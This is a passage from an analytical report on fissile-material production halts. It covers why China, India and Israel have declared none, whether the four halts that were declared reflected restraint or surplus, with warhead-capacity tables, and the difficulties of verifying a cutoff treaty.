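| United States | Abstained | In favour |
| Britain | In favour | In favour |
| France | In favour | In favour |

*Committee votes, from the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).*

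Paragraph 5 passed by 141 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The vote is a poor guide to which governments are willing to stop producing fissile material, since Russia opposed the paragraph and the United States abstained, although both have declared halts. Governments' explanations of their votes are more useful, because a government could object to the wording on the treaty, the wording on halts, or both.

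### China's reasons for not declaring one

China gave almost no reason for its vote. Its delegate called the resolution's language on several subjects, including the production moratorium, "not objective and balanced", but did not say what was wrong with it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). China's reasons have to be inferred from its broader statements on disarmament.

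China says it wants a treaty. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, its ambassador for disarmament supported negotiations under the Shannon mandate, provided that the Conference on Disarmament first agrees a "comprehensive and balanced" programme of work and all key states take part. In April 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that the Conference is the only appropriate forum. As long as Pakistan blocks talks there, China can support a treaty on these terms without accepting any limits.

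China also argues that the states with the largest arsenals must cut first. China's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), delivered at that year's NPT review conference, said deep cuts by those states would create the conditions for others to join. It said each nuclear power should choose its own transparency measures, because their forces and circumstances differ. The statement did not mention fissile material, but the same reasoning would count against a halt. By IPFM's estimates, the United States has about 13 times as much weapons plutonium as China, and Russia about 30 times as much. A permanent halt by all three would preserve those ratios unless the larger powers gave up material.

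China does not object to voluntary pledges in general. It observes a moratorium on nuclear tests, and Shen urged the United States to reaffirm the five nuclear powers' commitment to one. The test moratorium may favour the United States, since China says it has carried out the fewest tests of the five. But the moratorium doesn't limit how many warheads China can build from designs it has already tested, whereas a lasting halt in fissile material production eventually would.

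China may want to keep the option of producing more fissile material because of American missile defences, which it says undermine strategic stability. A state that expects some of its missiles to be intercepted has a reason to build more of them. But China has not publicly linked missile defence to its refusal to declare a halt, so this is only a plausible motive.

### The pause China never announced

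The evidence that China stopped producing fissile material for weapons comes mainly from outside estimates, such as those in Kristensen and Korda, which put the end of HEU production in 1987 and of plutonium production in 1991. IPFM also leaves China off its list of states still producing it. China's small estimated stocks are consistent with a long pause.

The closest thing to official support is a passage in China's April 2026 report to the NPT review conference. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that China had closed nuclear weapon "research and production facilities" in Chongqing, Qinghai and other areas, and offered this as proof that it was not pursuing an arms race. The ministry gave no dates and did not say that the closed sites had made fissile material or that China had stopped all production of it.

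By not declaring a halt, China gave up the diplomatic credit that the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT claimed for theirs, but it can resume production without breaking a promise. Other governments have no official end date to check against the evidence and no statement of which activities have ended.

China's lack of a declared halt mattered less when the country had little capacity to separate plutonium and reported its civilian stock every year. As of 2 March 2026, it had filed no reports for 2017 through 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*. During those eight years it was building the large reprocessing plants near Jinta, so its last reported figure is a poor guide to its current stock. A missed report does not by itself indicate a weapons purpose, and the United States also missed the one for 2023.

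China's arsenal is also growing. In a joint statement in 2025, France, Britain and the United States complained of a "significant and opaque build-up" by one nuclear-weapon state that had declared no production moratorium. They did not name China, but it is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without a declared halt. A few days later, according to the United Nations, the American delegate called China's expansion the largest since the end of the Cold War. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. In May 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs dismissed a proposed multilateral arms control dialogue as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal.

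### What the fast reactors are for

China has built two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-east coast. A fast reactor can have a layer of uranium-238, known as a blanket, around its core, and plutonium forms there too. If the operators remove the blanket early enough, the plutonium in it is weapon-grade.

Zhang (2026), who tracks China's nuclear plants for IPFM, reports that the first reactor began trial operation in mid-2023 and joined the electricity grid in early 2024. The second probably started trial operation in the autumn of 2026, though China has not announced this. Thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with the second reactor running, but they cannot confirm it because both reactors discharge cooling water through the same outlet.

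China presents the reactors as part of its civilian power programme. Critics suspect that it also wants them to make weapons plutonium, and the evidence so far doesn't settle the question. China has built a demonstration plant at Jinta to make mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, which a civilian programme that recycles plutonium would need. But the first reactor started on HEU fuel from Russia, and an industry source told Zhang that the second did too. As long as the reactors run on uranium, they use none of the plutonium that China separates elsewhere. China might be saving that plutonium for later fuel loads or for warheads, and without annual reports outsiders cannot tell how much there is.

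The best argument that the reactors are civilian is Russia's involvement. Under a 2018 agreement, Russia is to supply fuel for the CFR-600's whole operating life, and a contract signed in January 2019 covers the first seven years. Zhang notes that because the reactors use Russian fuel and technology, China is not allowed to use the material they produce for military purposes. That commitment is firmer than anything China has said about production in general. Russia voted for paragraph 6 of Japan's resolution, which China opposed.

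The commitment has limits. China owes it to Russia, so other governments depend on Russia to enforce it and have no inspection rights themselves. The known fuel contracts appear to cover only the first reactor, and no one has publicly reported a delivery for the second. China may also switch to its own fuel, from a production line it completed at Baotou in 2022. The condition on Russian technology should still apply after that, but China and Russia could disagree about what it covers. It would not cover plutonium that China extracts from the spent fuel of its other reactors, unless those reactors have their own conditions.

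China's enrichment plants raise a similar question about uranium. Zhang expects three large new centrifuge plants to start up from late 2026. His figures for the three main sites add up to a capacity of 15.5 to 17 million separative work units a year. China plans to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2030, which by his assumptions would need about 14.3 million units a year. The expansion therefore looks largely civilian, but making a kilogram of weapon-grade HEU from natural uranium takes only about 200 units. If China set aside 1% of this capacity and arranged the centrifuges to make HEU, it could produce roughly 800 kg a year, about four times Pakistan's estimated rate.

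### Why India wants a treaty first

India gave a clearer reason for abstaining on paragraph 5 than China gave for its vote. India supports starting negotiations under the Shannon mandate, but the Permanent Mission of India (2025) called a production moratorium "by its very nature voluntary, reversible and not verifiable" and argued that a treaty would be binding, verifiable and irreversible.

This is a fair description of the four declared halts but an incomplete reason for refusing one. In the same speech, India reaffirmed its own "unilateral and voluntary moratorium" on nuclear tests, according to the United Nations record, and it can withdraw that pledge as easily as it could withdraw one on production. A halt on testing is easier for others to check, because seismic stations around the world can detect a nuclear explosion and no comparable network detects enrichment or reprocessing. India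 could therefore be fairly confident of catching Pakistan or China testing, but less confident of catching them making plutonium.

A unilateral halt is unattractive to India because of its two rivals, Pakistan and China. Pakistan would be under no obligation to stop producing. Even if it did stop, India would still have to consider China, which has about four times as much weapons plutonium as India, plus 14 tonnes of HEU for weapons, and has kept its right to make more. India describes its policy as "credible minimum deterrence", and the minimum it needs depends partly on what Pakistan and China build.

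A treaty would address India's concern about China better than a declared halt would. The American and French drafts both require China's ratification to take effect, so India would not have to stop production before China was bound. India could also wait to see whether Pakistan joined before joining itself. A treaty would leave China's existing stock of fissile material in place, but India seems willing to accept that in return for a limit on the stock's growth.

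India also loses nothing by supporting talks while Pakistan prevents them, since it keeps producing in the meantime. Its statement did not offer to stop once negotiations began. If Pakistan dropped its objection, India would have to show whether it was prepared to open its uninspected plants to inspectors, and it has given little sign so far that it is. India abstained on paragraph 6 as well, noting that it has not joined the arrangement for reporting civilian plutonium and accepts no safeguards obligations beyond its existing agreements with the IAEA.

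### Why Israel keeps its distance

Israel, Pakistan and Iran asked for the 2025 vote on keeping the cutoff treaty on the General Assembly's agenda, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The First Committee approved the decision by 167 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly approved it by 166 to 2, with 9 abstentions.

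Israel told the committee that the treaty's relevance to current proliferation problems was "questionable", because those problems include states breaking nuclear agreements they have already made. It said it had long held that a cutoff could be part of a regional security arrangement that everyone in the Middle East accepted, but that the conditions for such an arrangement were far from being met.

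Israel has legitimate reasons to doubt that a treaty would be enough. In the same debates, it pointed out that some countries in the region had joined the NPT and then run secret weapons programmes. A cutoff treaty would add little to what Iran has already promised as an NPT member, but it would impose a new restriction on Israel.

Israel's conditions put off any limit indefinitely. A regional arrangement would need the consent of Iran, whose delegate called Israel a "terrorist regime" in the same debates. Israel also voted against Egypt's resolution on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons, which passed by 171 votes to 3. Israel had supported earlier versions, but objected that the Arab states had begun a separate process in 2018 without its agreement.

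Secrecy gives Israel another reason to avoid a declared halt. It has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, so announcing that it had "stopped" producing plutonium for them would amount to an admission. It could instead say that it does not produce such material, without mentioning the past. But outside experts believe it still produces some, so the statement might be false, and other governments would ask to inspect the reactor. A treaty modelled on the French draft would go further by requiring Israel to declare any large reprocessing plant.

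Israel's other votes fit this explanation. It supported paragraph 6 on civilian plutonium, which would not require it to reveal anything about a military programme. It also signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and sends data from its seismic stations to the treaty's monitoring system. But it has not ratified the treaty, and one reason it gives is again the security situation in the Middle East.

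### How far the same explanation covers all three

A declared halt would limit China, India and Israel before they knew how strong their rivals would become. China cannot be sure how far American missile defences will develop, or how many weapons the United States and Russia will deploy now that New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, has expired. India has to allow for growth in both the Chinese and Pakistani arsenals. Israel has to consider whether Iran will build a nuclear weapon, especially because inspectors have lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

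China compares itself mainly with the United States, India with China and Pakistan, and Pakistan with India. So Pakistan is unlikely to stop production before India does, and India has little reason to stop while China is free to resume. A Chinese declaration would weaken one of India's arguments for waiting, but India would still be concerned about Pakistan.

Uncertainty about rivals doesn't explain everything, though. China apparently accepted a pause in production for decades while the United States and Russia had far larger stocks, but it has consistently refused to give up the option of resuming. The United States and Russia have already declared halts on production for weapons, so China's problem is more the size of their existing stocks than uncertainty about their future production.

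A need for more fissile material explains Israel's refusal to declare a halt less well than it explains China's or India's. None of Israel's neighbours is known to have a nuclear weapon, and if every country in the region stopped producing fissile material today, Israel would keep its lead. Fear of Iran explains why Israel wants to keep its existing weapons, but not why it would need more plutonium. Its wish to avoid questions about its nuclear programme explains the refusal better.

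## Did the four states stop out of restraint or because they had enough?

The United States, Russia, Britain and France could all build many more warheads from the plutonium they already have, which explains why they were able to close their plants. It explains less well why they announced the halts, where the wish to set an example probably mattered more. The question matters again because France decided in March 2026 to enlarge its arsenal for the first time since 1992. It plans to use old material, so it has not yet had to choose between keeping its halt and making new plutonium.

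### What the governments said and when

If the halts were acts of restraint, they were meant to set a standard for other states to follow. President Bush presented the American halt of July 1992 as part of a plan to stop the spread of weapons. In the fact sheet that Ledogar circulated in Geneva, the White House linked the halt to similar steps Bush had proposed for the Middle East in May 1991 and said the United States would seek an indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995. Most members of that treaty had no nuclear weapons, and Washington could cite the halt to them as evidence of its own restraint.

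The British and French governments also announced their halts at useful moments, with an audience in mind. Hurd spoke at the 1995 conference deciding on the extension, and France declared its halt just after its last series of nuclear tests.

A state that no longer needs to produce gives up little by setting an example, and critics made this point immediately. Bellamy reported in *Bush announces new nuclear cut-back* (The Independent) that some observers thought further production would be "nonsensical" anyway, because the United States was dismantling thousands of warheads and had to dispose of the material. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, a nuclear watchdog group, called the announcement "fairly insignificant". He would have preferred a freeze on nuclear testing.

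Britain seems to have been less ready than the United States to stop in 1992. NonPro Archive's *Pages 76-78 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023) summarises a message from Bush to the British prime minister, John Major, on the day of the American announcement. Major had raised a concern about the pledge at Camp David, and the two governments had agreed on wording that would not create problems for Britain. It is unclear what worried him, but Britain was still delivering plutonium to its warhead factory, and an American halt could have drawn attention to the deliveries. Britain announced its own halt less than three years later, as those deliveries were ending.

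### "Awash in plutonium"

The best evidence of a surplus comes from American officials in 1988, the year the United States last produced plutonium. In February, Energy Secretary John Herrington testified: "We're awash in plutonium. We have more than we need." His undersecretary said that a two-year moratorium would not harm national defence. *The Draft Environmental Impact Statement on the Special Isotope Separation Facility* (Cochran and Reicher, 1988) quotes both men. Cochran and Reicher had a reason to stress the surplus, because they worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was campaigning against a new plutonium plant, but the officials they quoted came from the department that wanted to build it.

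They also explained in their testimony how the surplus arose. The department based its plutonium production on a classified forecast of how many warheads the country would build. Senator Mark Hatfield found that the forecast had been too high throughout the previous six years, and that one five-year projection was too high by an average of 35%. Between 1980 and 1985 the department nevertheless doubled plutonium production from its level under President Carter.

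Old warheads were a much larger source of plutonium than any single reactor. The United States was retiring about 1,600 a year, each with an average of 3.6 kg of plutonium, which made nearly 6 tonnes available annually. Hanford's N-Reactor could produce only 600–700 kg a year, and the Department of Energy had recently put it on standby, saying it needed less plutonium.

Demand fell further when the Soviet Union broke up. In January 1992 Bush cancelled the W-88, the last warhead the United States was still producing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Stop Production of H-Bombs*. That left the country with no warheads in production or on order for the first time since the nuclear age began. Six months later, Bush promised not to make fissile material for warheads.

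Despite the surplus, the department meant to keep its ability to produce more. In 1988 it still wanted the new plant, a $1 billion facility in Idaho that would use lasers to turn lower-grade plutonium into weapon-grade material. Herrington called it an "insurance policy". The department also planned to have at least one new production reactor by 1999, and expected to spend $70 million in 1990 to keep N-Reactor ready to restart.

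Some of these ambitions survived until shortly before the pledge. In April 1991 the Department of Energy thanked Congress for supporting a $623 million request, part of which would help resume plutonium work at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made warhead cores. The department also had an office for new production reactors. Bush therefore pledged not to use an option that the government had recently spent money to preserve. The government needed little more plutonium at the time, but the pledge left it somewhat less protected against a later shortage.

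### Safety, lawsuits and clean-up

Another possible explanation, largely unrelated to restraint or surplus, is the condition of the plants. In 1988 the department closed three reactors at Savannah River to repair structural problems and improve management. Later that year, defence officials pressed Herrington to restart them at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Chief Cites Pressure to Open Troubled A-Plant*. He refused to restart them until staff had tested them for cracks, because he feared that another shutdown would destroy public confidence. He expected the reactors to run for another ten years after the repairs.

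Environmental groups went to court to delay the restart until the department had studied its effects. Herrington accused them of "talking environment but thinking unilateral disarmament", which the Natural Resources Defense Council called "silly". He had some grounds for suspicion, because in November 1987 a coalition led by the council had asked President Reagan to stop plutonium production for two years, without waiting for the Soviet Union, to encourage arms talks. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, was among those who signed the request.

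The pressure to restart the reactors came from the military's worry about tritium, which decays by 5.5% a year and which only these reactors could supply. It therefore does little to undermine Herrington's claim that the country had too much plutonium. The dispute is also good evidence that the government was willing to bear some military risk for safety's sake.

The way production stopped also suggests that nobody had planned a permanent end. When the Department of Energy stopped making weapons in the late 1980s, much of its plutonium was in a form or packaging unsuitable for long-term storage, according to *Department of Energy* (1998), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Clean-up later competed with production for money. Officials expected cancelling the W-88 warhead to save about $1 billion and wanted to spend most of it cleaning up environmental damage from bomb-making.

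American plutonium production therefore seems to have ended with reactor closures that officials expected to be temporary. The country had plenty of plutonium, so officials could leave the reactors shut without weakening the arsenal, and the 1992 pledge made the halt official policy.

The evidence on motives is thinner for the other three. Russia had already stopped using its reactors' plutonium in weapons, so closing the reactors required little military sacrifice, and American money helped pay for the power plants that replaced them. Having enough material would explain why France stopped running its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, but it is harder to explain why France also destroyed the equipment instead of keeping the plant on standby, as the United States did with N-Reactor.

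### How many warheads the plutonium could supply

The table shows how far each state could expand its arsenal without producing more plutonium, assuming 4 kg per warhead. That figure comes from IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new* (2026), which estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium. It is close to the American average of 3.6 kg in the 1980s. The table also includes China for comparison, although China has never declared a halt.

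| State | Plutonium in or available for weapons, tonnes | Warheads possible at 4 kg each | Warheads in the military stockpile | Warheads including retired ones | Plutonium per existing warhead, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.4 | 9,600 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 7.6 |
| Russia | 88 | 22,000 | 4,400 | 5,420 | 16.2 |
| France | 6 | 1,500 | 290 | 370 | 16.2 |
| Britain | 3.2 | 800 | 225 | 225 | 14.2 |
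| China | 2.9 | 725 | 620 | 620 | 4.7 |

*Plutonium at the start of 2025 and warheads in January 2026, from the tables in Kristensen and Korda. The last column divides the plutonium by all warheads, including retired ones.*

Assuming 4 kg of plutonium per warhead, all four states with a declared halt have enough for about two to four times as many warheads as they own, even counting those awaiting dismantlement. The last column shows the average amount per warhead at which the surplus would disappear, which is 7.6 kg for the United States and 16.2 kg for Russia.

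China's margin is much smaller. By this calculation, it has enough plutonium for about 105 more warheads, but the uncertainty in its stock means the total it could supply ranges from 575 to 875. At the lower end, China would already have more warheads than its plutonium could supply at 4 kg each, so either its warheads use less or its stock is larger than the low estimate.

The four states with comfortable surpluses have declared halts and China has not, as expected if states stop because they have enough. But China apparently stopped making weapons plutonium in 1991, so its surplus must have been larger before it began expanding its arsenal, and it did not declare a halt then either. The United States had enough HEU for weapons by 1964 but did not promise to stop making it until 28 years later. A surplus seems to make it easier for a government to declare a halt without giving it much reason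 to do so.

### What the calculation leaves out

The table uses present-day figures, but the four governments made their decisions decades ago. Cochran and Reicher estimated that the United States had about 100 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in 1988, about 85% of it in weapons, and 23,400 warheads at the end of 1986. By a rough calculation, 100 tonnes would supply 25,000 warheads at 4 kg each, only 7% more than the country had. The same calculation gives China a margin of 17% today.

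Herrington could still call this a glut because the arsenal was about to shrink. Cochran and Reicher calculated that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles would free 1.8 tonnes of plutonium, and that the strategic arms treaty then under negotiation would free about 14 tonnes more. China has a similarly small margin, but its arsenal is growing. Whether a government thinks it has enough depends heavily on how many warheads it expects to need.

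France probably had a larger surplus when it stopped. If its plutonium stock was about the same size in 1992 as now, it could have supplied 1,500 warheads when France had just over 540. France has since cut its arsenal by almost half, which has increased the surplus.

As with India and Pakistan, these theoretical maximums are higher than the number of warheads a state could actually build, and warhead designs differ in how much plutonium they need. For Russia, France and China, even the size of the stock is an outside estimate.

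France could run short of HEU before plutonium. IPFM estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 5 tonnes of HEU, or nearly 17 kg each. France's estimated 25 tonnes would supply about 1,500 warheads, the same number as its plutonium would. But if the lower estimates of 6 to 10 tonnes are right, France has enough HEU for only about 360 to 600.

### France's larger arsenal

On 2 March 2026, at the Île-Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron said, "I have ordered an increase in the number of nuclear warheads in our arsenal." He also said France would stop publishing how many it has (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). France had observed a ceiling of 300 warheads since President Nicolas Sarkozy announced it in 2008.

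Macron has kept the principle of "strict sufficiency" behind the reductions of the 1990s, but concluded that deterrence now requires more warheads. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives Russia's nuclear threats in its war against Ukraine as one reason. France also expects better missile defences to stop more of its warheads, and wants to reassure European allies as American priorities shift.

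The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the newspaper Le Dauphiné Libéré that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, and that this was entirely sufficient for the new warheads. France can therefore enlarge its arsenal without ending its production halt.

Her claim is plausible for plutonium. Doubling the arsenal to 600 warheads, about its Cold War maximum, would require 2.4 of France's 6 tonnes of plutonium and about 10 tonnes of HEU. A stock of 25 tonnes of HEU would be enough, but under the higher of the two alternative estimates, the expansion would use everything France had. France has not said how many warheads it plans to build or how much military material it has, so outsiders cannot tell how close it might come to running out.

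France is arranging to produce more tritium for its warheads because its existing stock will not last. Vautrin said France could not recycle tritium as it does uranium and plutonium, and had started a national programme to secure more. In March 2024 the government announced plans to make it in a civilian power reactor at Civaux, in western France. This does not break the halt, because tritium is not fissile material. But if France stopped producing fissile material because it had enough, we would expect it to reuse its reserves of uranium and plutonium while making new tritium, as it is doing.

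### New cores without new plutonium

The core of a modern warhead is a shaped piece of plutonium called a pit. A factory can make new pits by melting and recasting plutonium from old ones, without a reactor or a reprocessing plant. This produces more usable pits but no more plutonium, and the declared halts allow it.

The United States is expanding its capacity to make pits at Los Alamos in New Mexico and at Savannah River, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026), which summarises a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The United States has made no plutonium since 1988, so the new pits will need to use existing material. The expansion is not a return to plutonium production, even though Savannah River once had five reactors for that purpose.

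The United States has a large supply of old pits to draw on. The Pantex plant in Texas stored about 6,000 in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and about 10,000 in 1998, according to GAO. Kristensen and Korda put the number at nearly 20,000 in January 2026. At 3.6 kg each, these would contain about 72 tonnes of plutonium, far more than the 38.4 tonnes the country has in or available for weapons, so many of them must contain plutonium it has declared surplus.

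The United States could also enlarge its deployed force without making any pits. It has about 1,930 warheads in storage that it could prepare for use, and the legal limit on its deployed strategic warheads ended when New START expired in February 2026.

Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 and stopped disclosing the size of its stockpile. Building 35 more warheads would take about 140 kg of plutonium, less than a twentieth of the 3.2 tonnes Britain holds. Britain is also developing a replacement warhead, Astraea, in parallel with the American W93 programme. Replacing old warheads one for one need not increase the plutonium in the arsenal, although each new warhead might use more or less than the one it replaces.

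### Whether the halts would survive new demand

All four halts appeared to be holding at the beginning of 2025. IPFM did not list any of the four states among those still producing fissile material for weapons. The plans in France, Britain and the United States have not ended the halts, because these countries can meet the new demand with plutonium they already have.

Related commitments have weakened. In 2025, Russia and the United States abandoned programmes that would have made surplus plutonium harder to return to weapons. Washington may also end its voluntary halt on nuclear testing. The Korea Herald reported in April 2026 that President Trump had indicated he intends to conduct new tests and had accused other countries of testing secretly. States could also be accused of secretly breaking a production halt, which is harder to check than a testing halt.

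American policy on naval fuel shows that a government may start rebuilding production well before its stock runs out. The United States still has about 85 tonnes of HEU in reserve for naval reactors, according to IPFM's tables in Kristensen and Korda, but it has already ordered a pilot plant meant to produce more. The 1992 pledge exempts naval fuel. If officials foresaw a similar shortage of material for weapons, however, they would have to abandon the pledge or accept a smaller arsenal.

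That choice looks distant for plutonium. At 4 kg per warhead, the United States has enough to add about 4,600 warheads to its total inventory, and Russia about 16,600. Unlike tritium, plutonium also doesn't need regular replacement. None of the four has announced an expansion approaching these limits, although France's refusal to give a target leaves some uncertainty.

China could reach its limit much sooner. Its arsenal grew by about 20 warheads in 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda, and at that rate its spare plutonium would last roughly five years. It would then have to use less plutonium in each warhead, recycle old warheads or resume production. If it resumed production, the United States might still keep its own halt, but largely because the plutonium it made before 1988 would let it enlarge its arsenal for years without making more.

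## Can a production halt be verified?

If one of the four states secretly resumed production, other governments would need a way to detect it. In 2004 the United States told the Conference on Disarmament that inspectors could not effectively verify a cutoff, but it reversed that position in 2009. Both positions had some merit. Inspectors could readily confirm that known plants stay shut, but they could not account for every kilogram at a large working plant and might never find a small hidden one.

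### The American reversals

On 29 July 2004, Sanders, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said a policy review had raised serious concerns that "realistic, effective verification" was out of reach (*U.S. Proposals to the Conference on Disarmament*, 2004). *US Approach to the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (Sanders, 2004) gave the main reason that October. In a state under full safeguards, undeclared fissile material is enough to show a violation. But a nuclear-armed state under a cutoff could lawfully keep material made before the treaty away from inspectors, so anyone who found undeclared material would still have to prove when the state had made it and why.

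Ford argued in 2007 that no combination of methods would reveal cheating early enough for others to respond. The United States also warned that weak inspections could be worse than none, because they would give governments "a false sense of security". According to the Acronym Institute, American officials added that including inspections would delay the treaty's entry into force by roughly a decade. More than twenty years later there is still no treaty, so dropping inspections did not bring the quick result officials wanted.

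The Arms Control Association called the new policy "trust, but don't verify". It also reported that IAEA staff had concluded in 1995 that a system much like existing safeguards could verify a ban. According to UN Geneva (2006), Australia suggested a compromise that year in which states would agree on the ban first and settle the inspections in later agreements.

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, published by the Arms Control Association, President Obama called for a treaty that "verifiably ends" production. He gave no technical reasons for the change. That December, an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) said his administration believed a verifiable treaty was achievable, but the article still listed hidden plants, diversion from permitted uses and the protection of secrets as problems to solve. Ford (2009) complained in *FMCT Verification* that the new administration had not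 explained what was wrong with the old analysis, which was a fair complaint on the public evidence.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as "effective" verification. Ford used the American negotiator Paul Nitze's standard from the 1980s, which required inspectors to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that they should detect patterns of smaller violations. Ford accepted that a treaty limited to nuclear-armed states might have "a fighting chance" of meeting this standard. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, he wrote, secret material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance. He thought a global treaty would be harder to verify, because one or two weapons would matter a great deal in a country that had none.

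Schaper (1999) argued in *Verification of a Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty* that inspections need only make detection likely enough to deter cheating, and that some chance of undetected cheating always remains, even in states without nuclear weapons. Governments sometimes accept much less. Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau under Bush, noted in *The Foreign Service Journal* that the US Senate ratified the Biological Weapons Convention although negotiators had always rated its verifiability as low.

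Negotiators could also reduce the need to establish what fissile material is for. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, a 1996 study at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States by Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, assumes that a cutoff would put all newly produced fissile material under safeguards. Any undeclared new production would then break the treaty, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to tell new material from old.

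### Confirming that closed plants stay closed

Closed plants are the easiest to check. Inspectors can seal equipment, install cameras and radiation monitors, photograph the interior and return periodically to look for changes. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) concluded that these measures, with satellite images where appropriate, were enough to show that a plant was not operating and took much less work than inspecting an active one. The 1997 US–Russian agreement already allows seals and return visits at closed reactors.

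Some verification can be done from a distance. A production reactor gives off a lot of heat, which satellites can detect with thermal imaging, although the images can't always distinguish neighbouring reactors, as at Xiapu. Satellites are less useful for centrifuge plants, which give off little heat and can look like ordinary industrial buildings. According to IPFM, reprocessing plants need the most attention of all closed plants.

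Inspectors would also have to establish that a plant had made no fissile material between the day the treaty took effect and their first visit. Dismantling a plant largely removes this problem, as at Pierrelatte, where nothing is left to seal.

### Checking plants that still operate

At an enrichment plant, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory, which can detect tiny particles of HEU. This is a powerful test at a plant that has never made HEU, because any such particle would point to illicit production. But many plants in the nuclear-armed states made HEU in the past and still contain traces of it.

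IPFM suggests two ways to tell old particles from new ones. Different production runs may leave different mixtures of isotopes, and laboratories can estimate a particle's age. Uranium and plutonium slowly decay into other elements, which purification removes, so the amount of those elements present shows roughly when the material was last purified. IPFM thought this feasible for plants that had made no HEU for more than 20 years. It would help much less in Russia, which still makes HEU for permitted uses, because that production also leaves new particles.

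Dating plutonium has a similar weakness, which Ford raised in the Arms Control Association's *Five Plus Three*. If a state has reprocessed its old plutonium, the test dates the reprocessing, not the original production. States that purify plutonium when they recycle old warheads, as a cutoff would allow, could therefore have old material that looks new.

Reprocessing plants are even harder to verify, because plutonium is their normal product. Inspectors rely mainly on material accounting. They add the plutonium that entered the plant during a period to what was there at the beginning, then subtract what left and what remains. The result should be zero, but it almost never is, because every measurement has some error.

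A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing 1% plutonium, separates 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the typical error in its yearly balance is 1% of that, the error is 80 kg. The IAEA cannot rule out a weapon being made from 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity", so the error equals ten significant quantities.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, a loss must be about 3.3 times the typical error for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it. In this example that is 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities. More frequent balances would help inspectors catch a large, sudden loss, but a consistent error in the instruments would still add up over the year.

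This is why inspectors also use cameras, seals and detailed knowledge of a plant's pipes and tanks. At a new plant, they can check the design and install their own instruments before workers pour the concrete. At plants already in operation, radiation keeps inspectors out of some areas, and IPFM accepts that they would have to compromise.

Dougherty and colleagues concluded that many reprocessing plants in the nuclear-armed states could not meet a standard of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. They suggested a higher threshold, since a cutoff would aim to cap existing arsenals. Whether a higher threshold is acceptable depends on the country. A loss of 263 kg would equal less than 1% of American weapons plutonium, but more than 40% of Pakistan's. India's plants are smaller. If India separates 1.1 tonnes of plutonium a year, the same assumptions give a detectable loss of about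 36 kg, enough for four or five warheads at 8 kg of reactor-grade plutonium each.

### Looking for undeclared plants

Inspectors can't use seals or accounting to find a plant they don't know about. Sanders reminded the Conference in 2004 that less than a year earlier it had known nothing about Libya's nuclear programme or the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Intelligence agencies and satellites sometimes find such sites, but Dougherty and colleagues thought it would be a "severe challenge" to find a plant that made material for only a few weapons a year.

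States without nuclear weapons have already accepted stronger tools for this purpose. After the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the additional protocol. Countries that adopt it must report all their nuclear activities, and inspectors can take environmental samples over wide areas and ask to visit almost any site. At sensitive places the host may use "managed access", which limits what inspectors see but still lets them resolve the question that prompted the visit.

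Nuclear-armed states would want managed access at far more sites. The United States has accepted the protocol but can refuse a visit altogether on national security grounds. Ford pointed out that inspectors would also learn little from sampling at a weapons site that has handled fissile material for decades, because traces are already everywhere.

Another option is challenge inspections, which the French draft would allow. Dougherty and colleagues considered a quota of two a year for each party, so that visits would become routine and seem less accusatory. A state that demanded an inspection might also have to pay for it if inspectors found nothing, to discourage frivolous requests. But two inspections would cover much more in Israel than in Russia, and the charge would discourage poorer states even when they had good reason for suspicion.

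Ford also objected that if the same rules had to apply to everyone, the nuclear-armed states would insist on weaker inspections than the additional protocol provides, and a country such as Iran could then accept the cutoff's weaker rules instead of the protocol. The French draft partly avoids this problem by relying on the protocol in states that already accept it. IPFM would start with whatever inspections the nuclear-armed states could manage and bring them up to the NPT standard as soon as possible.

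### Naval fuel

Both draft treaties exempt naval fuel from the ban. In 2008 IPFM counted six countries with naval reactors: the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and India. Four or five of them used HEU. By then the United States had set aside 128 tonnes of surplus weapon-grade uranium for its navy, enough for more than 4,500 weapons by the IAEA's measure.

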